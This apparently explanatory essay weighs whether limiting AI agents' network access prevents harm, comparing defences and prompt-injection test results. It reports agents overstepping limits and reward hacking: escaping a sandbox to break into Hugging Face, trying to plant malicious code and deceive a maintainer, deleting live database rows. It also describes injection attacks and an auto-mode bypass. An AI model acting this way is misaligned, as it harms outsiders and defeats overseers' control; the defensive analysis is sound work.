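In one task, the assistant had to take a product's name from a deals website and look up its price elsewhere. The transfer was harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in four. In one of the attacks, the assistant received a private message on the social network with instructions to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs because the data never left the site, and SPIDES blocked it every time. A rule based only on sites, such as Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, would also allow this if the task needed that social network.

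The 0% figure assumes a perfect approver, who accepts every harmless request and refuses every request that an attacker has influenced. Anthropic's study with planted commands showed that real people are much less reliable. With fewer than two prompts per task, users might pay more attention, but the SPIDES tests had no human participants.

The labels are a bigger obstacle, because SPIDES depends on every trusted site labelling its content properly. Zverev and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be much work, and compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. Unlabelled text on a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so if a shop adds no labels, the assistant sees its reviews and the user's card details unmasked. Leaving the shop off the trusted list doesn't solve the problem, because SPIDES then treats the card details as public and applies weaker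 checks to purchases.

### Illustration: booking a train

Suppose a user wants to attend an event on Friday and asks an assistant to book a train that arrives in time. The user provides a link to the event's website, wants to bring a bicycle, and has a card saved with the rail company. The job takes seven steps, and each step on the rail site requires one click or form submission.

For the site set, the assistant can read and write on the rail site but only read the event site. As in Chrome, it asks before using a saved password or making a purchase. For SPIDES, the rail company is on the trusted list and labels its pages correctly, but the event site isn't on the list.

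| Step | Stored copies | Task-specific site set | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the rail company's bicycle rules | Works | Works | Works |
| 2. Search for Friday's trains and fares | Fails | Works | Works |
| 3. Sign in to the rail account | Fails | Asks the user | Works |
| 4. Find the event's start time | Works if the saved page is current | Works | Works, with the time masked at first |
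| 5. Select a train | Fails | Works | Asks the user |
| 6. Choose the saved card | Fails | Works | Asks the user |
| 7. Confirm the payment | Fails | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| **Steps that fail** | **5** | **0** | **0** |
| **Approvals** | **0, but the user does 5 steps by hand** | **2** | **3** |

With stored copies, the assistant can only help the user prepare. The other two approaches let it finish the booking, but they prompt the user about different steps. The site set prompts the user twice, for the password and the purchase, regardless of what the assistant has read. If the event page contained an instruction to buy a first-class ticket, the user could notice only at the payment prompt. SPIDES prompts the user about the last three steps because, to choose a train, the assistant had to reveal the start time, which came from an untrusted page.

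The number of SPIDES prompts depends on the order of the work. In the table, the assistant does everything it can on the rail site before it reveals the start time. If it revealed the time first, all six steps on the rail site would need approval.

If the user had included the start time in the request, the assistant wouldn't have needed the event page, and SPIDES would have let it buy the ticket without prompting the user. The page's author couldn't have influenced the purchase, but the assistant could still have picked the wrong Friday, so a careful user would also want to confirm the purchase.

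## How much harm the restriction prevents

The case for a restricted connection depends on three premises:

- Assistants with open internet access will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions or go beyond their user's.
- Much of the harm they then do requires the connection.
- Narrowing the connection removes more of that harm than it leaves.

If assistants hardly ever misbehaved, did most of their damage inside the sandbox, or could easily get around the limits, restricting their internet access would make them less useful and add little safety.

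### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an assistant has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each assistant was supposed to work alone and have no internet access, though it could reach an internal service for installing software packages.

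The assistants got past these limits, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI attributes it mainly to reward hacking, because the assistants were looking for a way to pass their tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the assistants discussed with one another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 assistants had communicated when they should have been isolated. They gained nothing by it, as most already had the right answer and kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it.

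OpenAI ran the July assistants without several safeguards that its customers' versions have. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The July assistants are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary product would attack infrastructure.

OpenAI also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the assistants entered Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Alerts also prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*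 (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and added network controls, so that one compromised component should not be enough to give access to the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused some training, and it acknowledges that the work has been expensive and has delayed its research.

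Most of this account depends on OpenAI's word. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says checking OpenAI's own report was outside the investigation's scope, and that the published version omits information the investigators considered important.

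### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which the assistants did have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had left the internet open so that the assistants could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

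In 10 of the runs, assistants took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an assistant tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Nine in 43 is a high rate, but the runs weren't independent. One assistant took most of the actions during a long effort, and later assistants found and reused what it had left online.

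The test also made misbehaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the assistant to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the assistants to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't be sure when they understood that these outsiders were real people. But some assistants overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor on the test itself and is now adding one that can block actions as they happen. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is extending them to this kind of test. Internet access will need a justification each time instead of being the default.

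### Overstepping in everyday work

OpenAI and AISI both asked highly capable models to break into systems, with some of the usual protections turned off. That is quite different from a developer asking an assistant to install a spreadsheet package.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where a reviewer model makes most of those decisions.

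These were flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions is presumably much lower. Still, assistants in real use sometimes cause serious damage that nobody asked for.

### The auto mode test

The evidence on prompt injection is more reassuring, at least for some models. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex with prompt injections. The company wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft, financial fraud or password theft.

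| Models and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But the second row shows that the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, about two of the 2,160 attempts succeeded. The test therefore provides good evidence of the models' own resistance but very little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

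Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who optimised attacks against Opus 5 would probably do better.

Zero successes in 720 attempts don't prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, the rate could be as high as about 0.4%, using the usual 95% limit. But repeating a scenario ten times gives little evidence about other scenarios. Counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the limit to about 4%.

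GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much depends on the model. At a success rate of 5.83%, an attacker who gets 20 independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Current products may do better, because OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review and Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, which lacked the protections built into either company's tools.

Willison responded the day after Anthropic published its results. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted "more independent confirmation".

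Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code to run in auto mode despite its checks, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that each version of the attack was run only five times and succeeded three or four times, and notes that Rehberger warned against treating these results as a general success rate.

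Willison later added that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of zero, but it shows that an assistant that resists hidden instructions can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Rehberger recommends running unattended assistants in a sandbox, restricting their network access, and monitoring them, and Willison agrees.

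### Which harms need the connection

A thief can't use stolen data until it leaves the sandbox, which is why Willison's lethal trifecta includes a way to send data out. Other kinds of harm vary in whether they need internet access. The table includes three actions that Claude attempted during Anthropic's own work and auto mode blocked.

| What assistants did or attempted | Did it need a route to the outside? |
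|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | No, OpenAI's internal network was enough |
| Tried to get malicious code into a public project during AISI's test | Yes |
| Tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Yes |
| Tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and to delete machines in the middle of training jobs | No |
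| Tried to give an account full control of a cloud service when the task called for permission to read bills | Only the connection that the task already needed |

Half of these actions needed an outside connection beyond what the task required, but six publicised cases can't show the general proportion. The actions that needed the connection would have affected people who had no part in the work, or put private material where its owner couldn't get it back. The others affected systems that the operator had put within the assistant's reach, so the operator can limit the harm by granting fewer permissions and keeping backups.

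A restriction can fail to prevent even the harms that need a connection if it limits the wrong thing. AISI allowed internet access for downloading tools, and an allowlist for that purpose would probably include GitHub, where the attempt to insert malicious code took place. Only a rule limiting the assistant to downloads would have blocked the attempt.

### Instructing the model or blocking the request

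Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared defences that rely on the model with defences that check its requests. They asked an assistant to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to send private data to an attacker's site. They ran this test 30 times with no defence and 30 times with each of eight defences.

| Defence | Runs in which the assistant tried to send the data | Runs in which data left |
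|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction to treat web content as data, not commands | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filtering for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filtering for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
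| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist row shows the effect of a network limit most clearly. The hidden instruction fooled the assistant in all 30 runs, but no data left in any of them, so the limit worked without the model having to recognise the attack.

However, the 0% was almost guaranteed, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the list, which any working allowlist would block. The experiment doesn't measure leaks through permitted sites.

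The results for the two content filters are harder to explain, so they are weak evidence that filtering works. A filter that checks outgoing requests shouldn't affect how often the assistant tries to send one, yet the attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided or disguised the kinds of text the filters detect, but don't explain how it would have known about the filters.

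The figures for instructions and tags probably overstate how easy it is to fool a current assistant. The researchers tested only one small model, qwen2.5:7b, and put the private data directly in front of it. Without permission checks, 0.09% of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. For an operator using one of those models, an allowlist would stop far fewer successful attacks than the figures for instructions and tags suggest. It would still help against attacks that the model hasn't learned to resist.

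### When the limits fail

Results like these come from tests in which an assistant makes a forbidden request and is refused. The July assistants instead defeated the restriction on their internet connection. That incident best shows why operators might want restrictions, but it also shows that a restriction can fail completely.

Crosley, in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, reports that another network limit, an allowlist at Hugging Face, kept the same assistants out of the company's production database. The account is second-hand, from a personal blog, and the allowlist restricted who could reach the database rather than where an assistant could go. If the account is correct, it supports OpenAI's decision to add barriers that don't all depend on the same component, because an assistant that gets through one may still be stopped by the next.

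A restriction is also least reliable against the assistants that would worry an operator most, the persistent ones. An assistant that misreads its task may stop at the first refusal, but one that keeps looking for a way around, as the July assistants did, may eventually find a fault that nobody knew about.

### Illustration: multiplying the premises

Together, the three premises give a rough estimate. Let *p* be the share of attacks that succeed without a restricted connection, *s* the share of the resulting harm that needs the connection, and *r* the share of that harm that the restriction blocks. The restriction then prevents *p* × *s* × *r* of the attacks from doing harm.

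Suppose *s* is 80% and *r* is 90%. Both numbers are invented, though most of the harms that counted in Trajectory Labs' test do need a connection. For 1,000 attacks like the ones in that test, the result is:

| Model and setting | Successful without the restriction | Prevented by it | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 190 | 137 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, auto-review | 58 | 42 | 16 |
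| Anthropic's latest models, checks bypassed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The restriction removes 72% of the harm in every row, but that amounts to 137 attacks for one model and less than one for another. In this calculation, an operator with a highly resistant model benefits little from the restriction unless a single successful attack would be disastrous or attackers find better methods.

The restriction prevents a share of all harm equal to *s* × *r*, where *s* is the share of harm that needs the connection and *r* is the share of that harm the restriction prevents. If *r* is 90%, *s* has to be at least 56% for the restriction to prevent more than half of all harm. If *r* falls to 60% because the allowlist includes sites where anyone can upload files, *s* has to be more than 83%.

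This calculation works for an assistant that someone has fooled once, but not for one that spends days looking for a gap in the restriction, because *r* could fall to zero during that time.

### The boxing objection

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* raises a more fundamental objection, that an AI with no influence on the world is "safe, but useless", and that any way of making it useful gives it influence. The piece is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about machines far more intelligent than people.

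One example is an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to use its advice to build new technology. If the technology is beyond human understanding, Alice will have to carry out steps she can't evaluate, so the AI can act through her even if it never tries to manipulate her. Limiting its internet connection wouldn't help, because the harm could come through the work that people wanted from it.

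The argument is strong for a machine whose inventions nobody can check. In the repair job, however, the developer can read the change, run the tests and reject the result. The assistant can still have influence through its useful output, but that output goes first to a developer who can understand it.

That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because people already accept code without fully understanding it. In AISI's incident, only an alert maintainer stopped the malicious change. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable assistant.

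Safety with present systems also comes in degrees, though the objection treats it as something an operator either has or loses. A connection with a channel capacity of 50 bits can't carry away a customer database, whatever the assistant tries. Present systems are also clumsy, so a partial barrier can delay them long enough for people to notice. The July assistants overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services until it went down, which led the company to open a security investigation before the investigators understood what they had found. A more capable system might have left no such sign, so this reply will probably weaken as models improve.

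If Anyone Builds It also predicts that developers won't confine their systems, because connected assistants make more money and a cautious company would lose to a reckless one. The record so far is mixed. AISI had made open access the default for its cyber tests even though it has nothing to sell. After the July incidents, AISI and OpenAI both tightened their controls, and OpenAI accepted delays to do so. If Anyone Builds It also warns that developers' limits on what an AI's code can do regularly fail, and the intrusion into Hugging Face fits that warning well.

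### The dispute over WebGPT

In 2022, AI safety researchers had a more practical version of this argument about WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web and following links. OpenAI found that, on questions like those in its training, the best version of WebGPT was about as accurate as the people who had written the example answers. The project's lead researcher wanted to explore ways of making models truthful.

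Critics agreed that a model as weak as GPT-3, on which WebGPT was based, could do little harm online, but they objected to the direction of the work. They argued that training a model by reward on the live internet encourages it to act independently in a place where its actions have permanent effects and people can't easily supervise it. The model could also keep notes online, which would undermine safety plans that depend on it having no lasting memory. They considered denying internet access an obvious precaution, and thought even a moderate restriction would help by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people.

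Defenders of internet access replied that the restriction prevented too little harm to justify its drawbacks. A model clever enough to do serious harm with internet access could probably do it without, through its access to a company's internal systems and its part in building the next model. Keeping a model offline also makes it less useful, and a developer who compensates by building a cleverer model increases the larger risk. They preferred a weaker model with more access. They also expected early failures to do little damage and to be instructive, and worried that restricting access would make people feel safe with a model they should never have built.

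The defenders accepted some restrictions, but they thought it made more sense for developers to set up training carefully than to impose a general ban on browsing.

Events in 2026 bear on several of these predictions:

- *Training can encourage overstepping.* OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the July model, and that training then reinforced them. This supports the critics, although OpenAI had turned off internet access in many of those environments.
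- *A capable model can do harm without internet access.* The July assistants damaged OpenAI's own systems and got online despite the restriction, which supports the defenders. AISI's assistants didn't attack their sandbox, so keeping them offline might have prevented all 19 actions. But they already had the internet and therefore less reason to break out.
- *Early failures are cheap and instructive.* OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and both organisations changed their controls. The defenders had specifically expected examples of reward hacking to teach developers a lot at almost no direct cost. The lesson came, but part of the cost fell on Hugging Face, which had no role in the test.

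No event has tested the defenders' main claim, that a weaker model with more access is safer than a stronger model with less. Their claim about usefulness has some support. In tests by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, a small model with search outscored a larger one without it on HotpotQA. But the small model searched only stored documents, so a developer can get some of the benefit the defenders wanted from browsing without letting the model contact outside sites.
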